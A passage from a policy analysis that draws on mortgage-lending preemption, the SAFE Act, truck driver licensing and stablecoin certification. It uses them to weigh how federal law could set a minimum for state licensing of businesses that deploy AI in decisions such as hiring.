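The researchers found almost no effect on adjustable-rate refinancing loans, which defaulted about twice as often. The estimated effect was a 1.2 percent increase for loans made in 2004 and a tiny decrease for loans made in 2005 and 2006. For home purchase loans, national banks did no worse than the market trend. The researchers suggest that state laws were stricter on refinancing, so preemption removed less protection from people buying a home.

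In a version published two years later, *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws*, Ding, Quercia and colleagues (2012) again find a larger rise in default risk among exempted loans, but they call the result most robust for adjustable-rate refinancing, where their earlier report had found almost nothing. Both versions find an effect in the same direction, but the 20 percent figure deserves less confidence because the effect did not stay in the same part of the market.

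The sample has weaknesses too. It includes only riskier loans that lenders sold to investors, and only those still active in December 2006, so it misses borrowers who had already defaulted or refinanced. Nearly a quarter of the loans were in California. Columbia Law School's *Anti-Predatory Lending Laws Lead to Fewer Foreclosures* discloses that a program for state attorneys general, who had an interest in the answer, paid for the research.

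Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar (2015), in *Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom*, used the same rule to study the kinds of loans banks offered. In states with predatory lending laws, they compared OCC-regulated lenders with other lenders in the same county and month to remove the effect of local changes in demand. After the rule, the OCC-regulated lenders were about 14 percent more likely than the others to include a prepayment penalty, which about 30 percent of loans in the sample had. Their borrowers' credit scores were also 40 points lower on average. The result held when the researchers added states without such laws as a further comparison.

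They also found that where national banks had a large share of the market, competitors still under state law responded by offering more loans with risky features that the state laws did not restrict. These lenders were 7 percent more likely to make adjustable-rate loans, and 4 to 5 percent more likely to make loans on which the borrower put off repaying the principal. These effects were absent in counties where national banks had little market share. *Partial deregulation and competition* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2019), the published version, keeps the findings on prepayment penalties and on competitors, and adds that competitors attracted borrowers with low introductory rates.

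If competition made independent companies' loans worse, Ding and colleagues may have underestimated the effect of preemption. Their method counts any deterioration at those companies as a change in the market, so it subtracts part of the damage they were trying to measure.

### The case that preemption mattered little

The best evidence that preemption had a small role comes from a 2015 draft by Di Maggio and colleagues, one of the studies that found an effect. They estimate that the change in national banks' own lending explains only about 10 percent of the increase in the riskier loan features. Most of the increase must have had other causes, such as investor demand for mortgage securities, although the estimate leaves out how competitors responded.

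National banks were a small part of the subprime market when the OCC displaced state lending laws. In states with strict laws, their share rose from 9 percent in 2004 to 20 percent by 2007, according to the Center for Responsible Lending's *Allowing National Banks to Ignore State Lending Laws Encouraged Risky Lending*. The Center, an advocacy group, presents the rise as evidence of harm. But independent lenders were going out of business in 2007, so national banks could have gained share without lending more.

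State law did not guarantee good lending either. Ding and colleagues found that independent companies' loans had higher odds of default than national banks' loans in every category and period, even though the independents were subject to state law throughout. California had a strong law by the researchers' definition and still became a center of the foreclosure crisis.

Mason, Kulick and Singer (2010) argue that preemption benefited consumers by reducing local barriers to competition. The American Bankers Association helped fund their article. The Heritage Foundation's *Prosperity Unleashed* (2017) denies that deregulation caused the crisis and blames government policies that distorted lenders' and borrowers' decisions.

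These arguments are convincing against the claim that preemption caused the foreclosure crisis, but weaker against the narrower claim that it made lending worse where it applied. National banks could have made safer loans than independent companies and still made riskier ones than they would have under state law. Two research teams, using different data and outcomes, found changes consistent with the narrower claim, though the size of the effect on defaults remains uncertain.

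There is less evidence that banks changed charters to escape state law. Ding and colleagues note that JPMorgan Chase and HSBC switched to national charters after the rule, and that national banks bought independent mortgage companies. But large banks had other reasons to want one national regulator, so the timing alone does not show that lending laws were the motive.

### Congress narrows the test

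The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required mortgage lenders nationwide to check that borrowers could repay. It also reversed *Watters*, so that a national bank's subsidiaries must again follow state law, and made it harder to preempt state law for national banks themselves.

The act lets the National Bank Act displace a state consumer finance law only if the state law discriminates against national banks or "prevents or significantly interferes with" their powers. The second test comes from *Barnett Bank v. Nelson* (1996), in which the Supreme Court let a national bank sell insurance in a small Florida town despite a state ban. Other federal statutes can still displace state law under their own provisions.

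Either a court or the Comptroller of the Currency can decide whether a state law fails the test. Congress required the Comptroller to base each decision on substantial evidence and to limit it to a particular state's law or laws in other states that are equivalent in substance. Before treating another state's law as equivalent, the Comptroller must consult the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which the act created. The Comptroller must also review each decision every five years. Courts give the decision only as much weight as its reasoning deserves.

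The Supreme Court did not interpret the test until *Cantero v. Bank of America* (2024). The case concerned escrow accounts, which hold money borrowers pay in advance for property taxes and insurance. New York requires lenders to pay at least 2 percent interest on these accounts. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, had held that the law could not apply to national banks because it tried to control one of their powers, regardless of how small the burden was.

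The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that approach. ABA Banking Journal's *Second Circuit rules NBA preempts New York's IOE law* (2026) explains that lower courts must make a practical assessment of how much a state law interferes, by comparing it with laws in the Court's earlier cases. In one, the Court held that federal law displaced New York's ban on national banks using the word "savings" in advertisements. In another, it let stand a Kentucky law requiring banks to hand over abandoned deposits. An interest requirement falls somewhere between the two, so even judges who compare the laws carefully can disagree.

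Federal appeals courts have split over state laws that require banks to pay interest on escrow accounts. In 2025 the First Circuit upheld Rhode Island's law and the Ninth Circuit upheld California's, although the Ninth relied mainly on its own earlier ruling. On May 5, 2026, the Second Circuit again ruled against New York, by two to one. Judge Myrna Pérez, dissenting, called the majority's reasoning "just a relabeling of the rejected control test", according to Mondaq's *Round Two In Cantero* (2026). She also noted that another federal statute requires lenders to pay interest on some escrow accounts as state law prescribes, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Second Circuit on Remand in Cantero* (2026). Congress is unlikely to have written that requirement if it thought such laws severely hampered banks.

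Ten days later, the OCC sided with the banks. Its *Preemption Determination on State Interest-on-Escrow Laws* (2026) concluded that federal law displaces state limits on a bank's power to decide whether to pay interest on escrow accounts. Consumer Finance Monitor's *OCC finalizes rules confirming preemption of state mortgage interest on escrow laws* (2026) reports that the decision covers New York's law and equivalent laws in 13 other states and territories, effective June 18. Critics told American Banker that the agency was reviving the approach Congress had curtailed after the crisis (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC preemption moves could be headed for Supreme Court*). Ten states have sued to block the OCC's rules (Finkelstein, 2026, *States sue OCC over mortgage escrow interest pre-emption*).

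On October 5 the Supreme Court asked the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before it, whether it should hear the New York, Rhode Island and California cases. According to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Takes Next Step Toward Resolving National Bank Act Preemption Split* (2026), the request does not commit the Court to hearing any of them. An appeals court has ruled that a national bank in Rhode Island must pay interest, while the OCC has decided that it need not. Congress narrowed the test sixteen years ago, but banks and states still cannot be sure what "significantly interferes" means.

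### When a stricter state law survives

Dodd-Frank has a separate rule for its consumer protection provisions. They displace a state law only if it is inconsistent with them, and "only to the extent of the inconsistency". A state law that gives consumers greater protection is not inconsistent. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau may decide whether a state law meets this standard, on its own initiative or when anyone with an interest files a serious petition. If the Bureau does not act, a court can decide in a lawsuit.

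This is the closest model for the federal minimum standard that Representative Trahan has proposed for frontier AI. It names an agency to compare the two laws, and its wording favors doing so provision by provision.

But the floor does not cover everything, because Congress wrote the consumer protection rule to leave the national bank test untouched. New York's interest requirement plainly gives borrowers more than they would otherwise get, yet national banks in the Second Circuit can ignore it. An AI law could create the same problem if one section was meant to preserve stricter state laws and another kept a separate test for a favored group of companies.

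Naming an agency also exposes the states to changes of administration. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau read the preemption clause in the federal credit reporting statute narrowly, but in October 2025, under new leadership, it read the clause broadly. That statute is separate from Dodd-Frank's floor, but the reversal shows that an agency can change its interpretation substantially when the text hasn't changed. In 2025 the Trump administration also tried to dismiss most of the Bureau's staff, which would leave fewer people to study a state law or answer a petition.

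### What carries over to AI

The mortgage episode shows the risk of displacing state law where federal rules barely apply. The 1994 lending law's price thresholds excluded nearly every loan, so it was not the national standard it appeared to be. The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause would similarly protect some companies that have no federal duties. State rules should also stay in force until a federal agency has the staff to enforce the duties that replace them.

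Exempting only some companies can also affect the rest. Suppose Congress excused employers from state hiring rules if they bought software from a federally audited developer. Competing employers would still have to follow the state rules, but might cut back on protections those rules did not require. The mortgage studies are a reason to expect this, but not a basis for predicting how large the effect would be in hiring.

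Agencies need limits on their power to decide whether federal rules preempt state law, particularly if they benefit from the decision. The OCC earns fees from the banks it exempts from state laws. The Commerce Department, which would oversee developers under the FRONTIER Act, has no such fees at stake, but part of its job is to promote American business. Congress could apply Dodd-Frank's requirements for evidence and regular review to any decision by the department that a state AI law is preempted.

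The comparison with banking is weakest on charters. Unlike a bank, an AI developer cannot yet choose between a state and a federal regulator, so it cannot avoid the Illinois audit by switching, and no agency competes for its fees. That would change if Congress created an optional federal license that exempted holders from state rules. Drafters who favor such a license would have to prevent developers from choosing it merely because its requirements were weaker.

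Banking law, however, applies directly to one group of deployers, national banks that use AI to score mortgage applicants. OCC rules already exempt these federally chartered banks' real estate lending from state licensing and registration requirements. If a state required a license to score applicants with AI, an independent mortgage company would have to get one, while a national bank would have a strong argument that it was exempt. The FRONTIER Act's general savings clause would not resolve this, because it limits only what that act displaces. To subject both lenders to the state requirement, Congress would have to say expressly that the National Bank Act does not preempt it.

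## Getting every state to license to a federal minimum

A clause subjecting national banks to state AI licenses would have no effect in a state that issued none, and the rule against commandeering prevents Congress from ordering states to issue them. Congress can instead provide for federal licenses wherever a state does not issue its own, as it did for people who arrange mortgages. It can also attach conditions to federal money, as it did for truck drivers, or let companies rely on a state's rules only after federal officials have approved them, as it did for issuers of digital currency.

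### What Congress may not order and what it may offer

The modern rule against commandeering comes from *New York v. United States* (1992). Congress wanted states to arrange for the disposal of low-level radioactive waste. It offered payments to states that met its deadlines and let states with disposal sites turn away waste from states that missed them. A state that still had no arrangement by 1996 would have had to take ownership of its producers' waste or pay for the harm caused by its failure to do so. The Supreme Court upheld the payments and the power to turn waste away, but struck down the ownership requirement. Congress could not order a state to regulate or to take over private companies' liabilities, so it could not make the state choose between the two.

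In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Court applied the rule to local officials, holding that Congress could not make county sheriffs run background checks on handgun buyers. By the same reasoning, Congress could not make Ohio's labor department process applications for a federal AI license. The sports betting case, *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), extended the rule to federal laws that forbid a state legislature to act.

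Congress may, however, offer a state the chance to regulate something that federal officials will otherwise regulate. The Court approved this in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981). Under a 1977 law on coal mining, a state could run its own permit program if the program met federal standards, and the Interior Department would run one in any state that did not. The Court found that this did not compel the states, because a state that declined did not have to enact, enforce or pay for anything. Tennessee gave up its program in 1984, and federal inspectors took over.

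The offer works only for activities that Congress could regulate directly. Private hiring is one, since federal law already covers discrimination and wages. A state's own use of AI is a harder case. In *Reno v. Condon* (2000) the Court upheld a federal law restricting the sale of drivers' personal data, including by state motor vehicle departments, because the law regulated the departments as owners of databases and did not make them regulate anyone else. In *Murphy* the Court added that the rule against commandeering does not apply when Congress regulates an activity that both states and private parties engage in. A federal license for every employer that scores applicants could therefore probably cover a state's own hiring. A license required only for decisions that governments make, such as who receives welfare benefits, would be easier to challenge.

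Congress can also influence states by attaching conditions to federal money. In 1984 it directed the Transportation Department to withhold 5 percent of certain highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. The Supreme Court upheld the condition in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). Under that decision, the spending must serve the general welfare, and the condition must be clear and related to the purpose of the money. The condition also must not make the state violate the Constitution or put so much pressure on it that the pressure amounts to compulsion.

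Seven justices found compulsion in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012). The Affordable Care Act would have let federal officials cut off all of a state's Medicaid funding if the state refused to extend the program to more poor adults. An average state stood to lose more than 10 percent of its budget, whereas South Dakota had risked less than half of one percent. After the ruling, states could refuse the expansion and keep their existing funds, and ten still had not expanded Medicaid at the end of 2025.

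A condition that requires states to license AI deployers would be safest if Congress attached it to a new grant for setting up the licensing agencies. The grant's purpose would match the condition, and a state that refused would lose nothing it already had. Attaching the condition to highway money would put more pressure on states, but highway money has little to do with AI uses such as scoring résumés.

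### What the SAFE Act requires

Before 2008, states regulated mortgage brokers with little coordination, and an originator who got into trouble in one state could often start again in another. The SAFE Act, which President Bush signed on July 30, 2008, combined state licenses with a federal minimum and a federal backstop. It applies to loan originators, whom the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking* (2021) defines as individuals who take home loan applications and offer or negotiate the loans' terms for pay, so only human beings can be originators. Clerical staff need no license, and neither do supervised loan processors who do not present themselves to the public as originators.

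An employee of an independent mortgage company in Ohio, for example, would go through these steps:

1. She submits fingerprints for a criminal history check through NMLS, the licensing system that the states share. She also authorizes a credit report and a search for findings against her by courts and agencies.
2. The state must refuse her if any government has ever revoked her originator's license. It must also refuse her if she has a felony conviction from the past seven years, or one from any time that involved fraud, dishonesty, breach of trust or money laundering. Guilty pleas count as convictions.
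3. The state judges whether her finances, character and general fitness suggest that she will work honestly, fairly and efficiently.
4. She takes at least 20 hours of approved courses. These must include three hours on federal law, three on ethics and two on lending standards for mortgages other than the standard 30-year fixed-rate loan.
5. She passes a written test with at least 75 percent of her answers correct. She must wait 30 days before retaking it, and six months after three consecutive failures.
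6. She meets a net worth requirement, obtains a surety bond (a third party's promise to pay claims against her) or pays into a state recovery fund.
7. Each year she must still meet these standards and complete at least eight more hours of courses to renew the license.

The act lets each state set the size of its bond or net worth requirement, provided it reflects the dollar amount of loans an originator makes. Federal officials can set a minimum by regulation.

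The state's agency has to meet minimum standards too. It must supervise originators effectively and have the power to suspend or terminate their licenses and to fine people who work without a license. It must also report violations to NMLS and give people a way to challenge the information NMLS holds about them. A state that adopted the 20 hours and the 75 percent pass mark would still fall short of the federal minimum if its agency had no power to suspend licenses.

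States had one year to comply, or two if their legislature met only every other year. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which first administered the act, could allow up to 24 more months if a state was making a good-faith effort. If HUD found a state's system inadequate then or later, it had to license the originators there itself. Federal examiners would inspect them and charge them for the cost. Under HUD's final rule, these licenses would be valid only in the state concerned, so originators would not get a national license even if HUD ran systems in several states.

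### Why bank employees only register

The act treats originators differently depending on who employs them. Originators only have to register if they work for a bank, a credit union, or a bank-owned subsidiary that a federal banking agency regulates.

| Requirement | Employee of an independent mortgage company | Bank employee |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints and criminal history check | Yes | Yes |
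| Credit report | Yes | No |
| Convictions that bar the applicant under the act | Yes | None listed |
| Courses before starting | 20 hours | None |
| Written test | 75 percent to pass | None |
| Bond, net worth or recovery fund | Yes | None |
| Courses each year | 8 hours | None |

The usual explanation for the exemption is that federal examiners already supervise the bank. The exemption was also consistent with the law at the time, because *Watters* had freed national banks' mortgage subsidiaries from state licensing a year earlier. Congress later reversed that ruling but kept the exemption for the subsidiaries' employees.

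The difference matters to applicants because, under the act, someone who failed the national part of the test could still take mortgage applications at a bank. Three in ten originators who had taken that part failed it, according to HousingWire's *SAFE Act*. Kromer and Bauer (2010), lawyers who wrote about the cost to lenders, pointed out that Congress had promised more uniformity but created a vast difference in compliance burdens. The Mortgage Bankers Association, the lenders' trade group, later asked regulators and Congress to require the same test for all loan officers. Inside Mortgage Finance's *MBA Wants to Extend SAFE Act Loan Officer Testing to Banks* (2014) called this somewhat unexpected because it would mean more work for the group's members.

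Hospitals, insurers and banks that already have a regulator will ask the drafters of an AI law for exemptions. An exemption makes sense only if that regulator examines how the business uses AI. If a bank examiner checks capital and loan losses but never looks at the software the bank uses to score résumés, the bank's supervision does not protect job applicants.

### How quickly the states complied

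By the time HUD issued its final standards in June 2011, just under three years after the SAFE Act became law, all 50 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico, Guam and the Virgin Islands had already enacted legislation, according to a federal housing official quoted in HousingWire's *HUD announces final SAFE Act standards for state compliance*. GAO, Congress's audit office, recorded that HUD did not propose its rule until December 2009. By then, the deadline for most states had passed.

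States could move first because the act itself set the numbers they needed, such as course hours and the pass mark. Two associations of state regulators, CSBS and AARMR, also wrote a model law for legislatures to copy and asked HUD to review it.

Passing a law did not get every originator licensed at once. CSBS and AARMR asked HUD to accept a licensing date of July 31, 2011, or later, for loan servicers' loss mitigation specialists, who help struggling borrowers avoid foreclosure. HUD allowed delays only where substantial numbers of originators faced unusual hardship that was not their fault or the state's. The law firm Orrick judged in *SAFE, or Out?* (2012) that every state had met the act's minimum requirements by November 2012.

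Federal officials seem never to have used the backstop. PolicyRisk's *SAFE Act* (2026), an online guide, states that no one has formally invoked it. The guide is weak evidence on its own because it misstates who administered the act before 2011, but its statement is consistent with Orrick's finding that every state complied. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which took over from HUD in July 2011, can still act against a state that fails to maintain its standards.

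The threat of a federal takeover probably helped, but it may not have been enough by itself. Most states had much less to do than they would with AI. Agarwal, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *Mortgage Brokers and the Effectiveness of Regulatory Oversights*, used an index of state broker rules from 1996 to 2006 and found that only Alaska, Colorado and Minnesota had practically none. Most other states could expand agencies and laws they already had. The foreclosure crisis gave legislators a separate reason to act.

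The cost to the states is unclear. GAO explained that HUD's cost figures were for a hypothetical case in which HUD ran the licensing in all 50 states. The figures covered costs to HUD and the individuals it would license, so they did not measure what the states spent.

### Whether licensing improved mortgages

No known study has isolated the SAFE Act's effect on loan quality, the number of originators or the price of loans. Such a study would be hard to design because every state changed its law within a few years, just after the subprime market collapsed. Researchers could compare licensed originators with bank employees, who only register, but banks and independent companies also differ in their customers and loans.

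Studies of the earlier state licenses for mortgage brokers offer clearer comparisons, because states tightened their rules at different times. Kleiner and Todd (2009), in *Mortgage Broker Regulations That Matter*, compared those rules with market outcomes from 1996 to 2006. The rules' overall strictness had no significant relationship with the outcomes, but requirements for a bond or minimum net worth did. Where these requirements were higher, there were fewer brokers and fewer subprime loans, but more of the subprime loans ended in foreclosure and more mortgages carried high interest rates.

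In slides from a 2008 talk, Kleiner offered the explanation that licensing may work mainly as a barrier to entry. With fewer competitors, the remaining brokers can charge more and take less care. Kleiner (2008) reported that the other broker rules had no consistent effects and that licensing did not look like a "silver bullet", though it might have some role. The finding on bonds could also have arisen because states with more bad loans raised their bond requirements. An earlier version of the study, Kleiner and Todd (2007), disclaimed a full causal interpretation.

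Later researchers used data on individual loans and found more benefit. Shi and Zhang (2018), in *The effect of mortgage broker licensing under the originate-to-distribute model*, studied loans that lenders had packaged and sold to private investors. Default rates rose less in states that had toughened broker licensing. The difference was larger for borrowers with low credit scores and in neighborhoods with large minority populations, where a careless or dishonest broker could probably do the most damage.

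Agarwal and colleagues examined 449,084 loans that brokers had arranged for New Century, a large subprime lender. When a state raised its bond or net worth requirement, brokers who were sole owners of their businesses screened borrowers more carefully, and fewer of their loans defaulted. Brokers organized as companies showed no such effect. The researchers attribute this difference to the fact that a sole owner bears the whole requirement, while several owners of a company share it. Companies arranged about 90 percent of the loans, so higher requirements improved only a small part of New Century's business. Sole owners' customers also paid more and had less access to credit, with some reasonable applicants not getting loans.

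These results conflict on loan quality. Loan-level data can be adjusted for differences between borrowers that state averages hide, which favors the later studies, though New Century was a single subprime lender. The evidence on price and access is more consistent, because Kleiner and Todd, like Agarwal and colleagues, associate higher financial requirements with costlier loans and less subprime lending. The SAFE Act specifies courses and tests in the most detail, but there is little evidence for them. The Act's record shows that Congress can get every state to adopt a minimum quickly, but it is not good evidence that the minimum protected borrowers.

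### Truck drivers and highway money

Before 1986, a truck driver could hold licenses from several states and spread traffic violations among them. Some states let anyone with an ordinary car license drive a tractor-trailer. The Commercial Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1986 limited each driver to one license and directed the Transportation Department to set minimum standards for the written and driving tests. States continued to issue the licenses. Drivers had about five and a half years, until April 1, 1992, to get a license that met the new standards.

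Congress enforces the standards through highway funding. A state that does not comply can lose up to 4 percent of certain federal highway funds in the first year and up to 8 percent in later years. The department can also bar the state from issuing commercial licenses. No federal license would replace them, so the state's drivers would have to apply to another state willing to license non-residents.

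Licenses of that kind, called non-domiciled licenses, are now in dispute. Most go to foreign citizens who have permission to work in the United States. In September 2025, after several fatal crashes involving foreign drivers, the department issued an emergency rule that limited the licenses to people with one of three types of work visa. The department also accused California of breaking the existing rules, for example by issuing licenses that stayed valid after a driver's permission to work expired, and threatened to withhold about $160 million.

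A federal appeals court suspended the emergency rule that November, but California's problem with the older rules remained. The state agreed to cancel about 17,000 licenses, then postponed the cancellations. In January 2026 the department announced it would withhold the money, and in February it issued a final rule with much the same visa limits.

Two features of this dispute would worry a state that agreed to license AI deployers in return for federal money. The standards can change long after the state has built its program around them, and the officials who judge its compliance answer to a president who may disagree with the state about much else. An administration that disliked AI licensing could penalize the states that took it most seriously. Congress could reduce both risks by putting the main standards in the statute and giving states time to correct mistakes before they lose any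 money.

Withholding money also doesn't protect anyone directly. If California lost $160 million and changed nothing, the same drivers would keep driving and the state would have less money for road repairs.

### Certifying state rules for stablecoins

The GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed on July 18, 2025, regulates stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. A company with no more than $10 billion of stablecoins in circulation can choose state supervision instead of federal, but only if the state's rules are "substantially similar" to the federal ones. The state certifies that they are, and a committee reviews the certification. The committee consists of the Treasury secretary and senior officials of the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The state must recertify every year.

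The review addresses a problem that arises when companies can choose their regulator. In *The New Fintech Federalism*, a 2022 law review article, Seymour argues that states competing to charter financial technology companies will make their rules too weak, because the chartering state collects all the fees while customers across the country bear most of the harm if a company fails. Small states have the strongest incentive to weaken their rules, since few of those customers live there.

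Certification leaves more to judgment than the SAFE Act does. It is easy to check whether a state requires 20 hours of courses, but officials can reasonably disagree about whether two sets of rules on a stablecoin's reserves are substantially similar. If the committee reads "substantially similar" strictly, states have to copy the federal rules, and if it reads the phrase loosely, the federal minimum barely constrains them. The stablecoin act's main provisions take effect no later than January 18, 2027, so there is little evidence yet of how the committee will use its power.

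If a state writes no rules, or the committee rejects them, companies there can apply for a federal license. If a federal regulator misses its deadline for deciding a complete application, the application "shall be deemed approved", according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal research site. This protects companies from slow officials. In an AI law, the same rule would let an employer use an untested résumé scorer if the agency was too short of staff to decide in time.

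### Choosing a method for AI

The three methods would work differently for employers that use AI to score job applicants:

| | Federal backstop, as for mortgages | Conditions on money, as for truck drivers | Certification, as for stablecoins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Just under three years for every state to pass a law, mostly by building on existing programs | About five and a half years until drivers needed the new license | Unknown; the method is too new |
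| Cost to the federal government | Low if states comply, high if many refuse | The grant, if the money is new; little if Congress withholds existing funds | Yearly reviews, plus a federal license for companies without a certified state |
| Legal risk | Low, after *Hodel* | Low for a modest new grant, higher for large existing funds | Low, if the state is free not to take part |
| When a state refuses | Federal officials license deployers there | The state loses money and its residents may have no protection | Companies there need a federal license |

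The federal backstop is the best of these options for AI because it is the only one designed to protect applicants in a state that does nothing. Its legal basis is also secure. But it would probably cost more than experience with the SAFE Act suggests, because federal officials never had to license anyone under that Act.

The Affordable Care Act let each state run its own health insurance marketplace or leave the job to the federal government. For 2014, the first year of coverage, about two-thirds of the states left all or part of the job to federal officials, some because they objected to the law and others because they wanted to avoid the cost. Both reasons would apply to AI licensing, for which no state has a general program to build on. Congress would have to fund a federal office that could serve perhaps twenty or thirty states, although fees from deployers could repay some of the cost.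 The threat of a federal takeover will not persuade states and employers if they can see that the office doesn't exist.

A state might also prefer the federal backstop because it is weak. If the federal office approved every applicant, employers would lobby their legislature not to create a stricter state license. The minimum therefore has to apply to the federal office as well as the states. The SAFE Act does this for mortgages by requiring any federal system to apply the same standards to applicants.

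Federal start-up grants would be a useful supplement. They could pay for staff who can evaluate AI systems, which would meet the objection that poor states cannot afford to take part. Congress should not rely on withholding existing funds, because the penalty would have to be small enough to satisfy *NFIB*, and a state that strongly opposed AI licensing might accept the loss.

Certification would suit integrators better than employers. A stablecoin company needs permission to sell across the country, so it has a strong reason to want its state certified. So does a software company that sells a résumé scorer in every state. An employer with a single office in Ohio gains nothing from certification if it can use the scorer without a license. Certification would have to come with a federal ban on unlicensed use, which would put most of the pressure on states to license.

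Timing is harder for AI than it was for mortgages. Congress could write 20 hours and 75 percent into the SAFE Act because courses and tests were familiar licensing tools. No one has an equivalent figure for how accurate a résumé scorer must be or how often a person should check it. Congress could put the simpler duties in the statute, such as who must apply and what the state agency must be able to do, and let a federal agency set technical standards later. States could then pass their laws before the agency finished, as they did for mortgages. A deadline that ran from the date of the statute could still arrive before the technical standards did. A backstop clause might therefore read:

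> Beginning two years after the Secretary publishes minimum standards under this Act, the Secretary shall license deployers in any State that does not license them to those standards. The State need not pay for or assist in this licensing. A State may take over the licensing at any time by showing that its law and its agency meet the standards. Any resident of a State may ask the Secretary to find that the State does not meet the standards, and may sue if the Secretary does not answer within 180 days.

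The sentence on payment and assistance keeps the clause within *Hodel*. The right to petition deals with a weakness in the SAFE Act, whose federal backstop starts only when the responsible official finds a state inadequate. An official who opposed licensing could avoid the duty by never making that finding. The clause would still have no effect if the Secretary never published standards, so Congress should also set a deadline for publishing them and let states license on their own terms until then.

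## What a state license for AI deployers would require

Nobody has written a minimum standard for AI deployers, so a federal backstop would have nothing to enforce. Two Colorado laws each contain much of what such a standard would include, although neither requires a license.

### Colorado's two laws

The 2024 act made deployers manage risk in advance. According to the summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a deployer of a high-risk system had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The law presumed that a deployer had taken reasonable care if it ran a risk management program, completed an impact assessment, reviewed each system every year and took several other steps, including telling the attorney general about any discrimination within 90 days of discovering it. A state could require much the same of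 license applicants.

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), relies mainly on informing people. An employer must tell applicants that it uses the technology. If the decision goes against an applicant, the employer has 30 days to explain it and the technology's role. The applicant can then correct wrong data and ask for a person to reconsider. The employer must keep records for three years but doesn't have to file anything with the state.

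The lighter law was much more popular. A work group that included consumer groups, hospitals and technology companies unanimously backed the draft framework behind it, according to CAID's *State Spotlight* (2026), a report on Colorado's AI legislation. The House had passed the 2024 act by 41 votes to 22. It passed the replacement by 57 to 6, according to the vote record in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). This support shows what legislators and businesses could accept, but nobody can yet say whether notices protect applicants, because the new duties start on January 1, 2027.

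Enforcement may start even later. After Colorado adopted its detailed rules on November 19, 2026, xAI had 28 days to ask a court to block the act. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that the attorney general cannot enforce the act until 14 days after the court rules on such a motion.

A state that replaces a notice law with a license should end the notice law on the day the license requirement starts. On its face, Colorado's new law starts the repeal of the 2024 act on January 1, 2027, six months after that act's duties were due to begin, although Morrison Foerster (2026) concluded that the act would never take effect. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, the attorney general avoided most of the problem by announcing that he would not enforce the old act over the summer.

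### Which uses should need permission

A state could require a license for every AI system in certain sectors, for systems that act without human involvement, for systems that affect many people, or for systems used for decisions with serious consequences. None of these criteria works well alone. A sector rule would cover a hospital's appointment calendar as well as its triage software. An autonomy rule would exclude a résumé scorer even if recruiters always follow its rankings, and a scale rule would cover music recommendations.

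Colorado's new law covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services if the technology "materially influences" them. To meet that test, the technology's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. The law doesn't cover spell-checkers, routine scheduling or fraud prevention.

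Much of what a license would require depends on when a person counts as having made the decision. Suppose 400 people apply for a job, software ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top 40 résumés. The employer can truthfully say that a person chose whom to interview, but the software alone rejected the other 360.

Colorado's draft rules of August 2026 dealt with this by putting the burden of proof on the business. According to Mondaq's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules For Its AI And Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026), the rules presumed material influence if the tool had scored, ranked or otherwise sorted the person, the decision-maker had seen the output or a selection based on it, and the outcome matched. The business could rebut the presumption with evidence of independent judgment. The state later revised this part of the draft, but a licensing law would need something similar, because each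 business would decide for itself whether it had to apply for a license.

Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers, and they found 18 audits. The researchers could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because an employer could decide, with no outside check, that its tool was not covered and publish nothing.

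Colorado's exclusion for tools that only summarize information leaves another gap. A summary that omits an applicant's nursing certificate can get her rejected even though the tool never scored her. A state could close this gap by treating a summary as a score whenever the decision-maker reads nothing else.

The state also has to be able to process the applications. For the new law's first fiscal year, Colorado gave its Department of Law $46,190 and assumed it would need four-tenths of one extra employee. That might pay for a few investigations, but not for deciding applications from the state's employers, lenders and landlords. Keeping the license for the riskiest uses, and asking less of the rest, would make the workload manageable:

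| Use of AI | Example | State requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Little effect on anyone's access to a job, home or service | Scheduling interviews | None |
| Influences a serious decision, but a trained person examines the evidence in every case | A loan officer reads the whole file alongside a score | Notice and registration |
| Decides, or removes people before anyone looks at their case | Ranking 400 résumés and showing 40 | License |
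| Acts alone where a mistake could cause physical injury | Renewing prescriptions | License, with a supervised trial |

Research on occupational licensing supports requiring licenses only in a narrow set of cases. A 2015 White House report, *Occupational Licensing: A Framework for Policymakers*, found that licensing raised prices by 3 to 16 percent in the studies it reviewed, and that most research detected no gain in quality. Kleiner and Soltas (2023) studied occupations that some states license and others do not. They estimated that licensing reduced employment and left workers and consumers worse off on balance, although consumers valued licensed services enough to offset about 80 percent of the higher prices.

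These findings apply only partly to AI licenses, because an employer refused one can still hire people by reading résumés, while a person refused a barber's license cannot cut hair for a living. The employer loses whatever the software would have saved. That loss will grow if employers come to depend on AI and no longer have the staff to do the work by hand.

### The firm, the product or the AI itself

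A state could license the firm that uses the system, the product, or a responsible person in the firm. Licensing the product would save effort because one review could cover every employer that buys it. But an applicant-scoring tool that works for warehouse jobs may work badly for nursing jobs, and a state that judged the product apart from its use would be regulating the developer. Licensing only a manager would give that person a strong reason to be careful, but the firm could replace her and keep using the system as before.

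Pharmacy permits are a good model for AI licenses. The state gives the permit to the pharmacy, which names a pharmacist who is responsible for its practice. A state could likewise license the firm that deploys AI. The license could list each system and its permitted use, and name a manager with authority to switch the system off.

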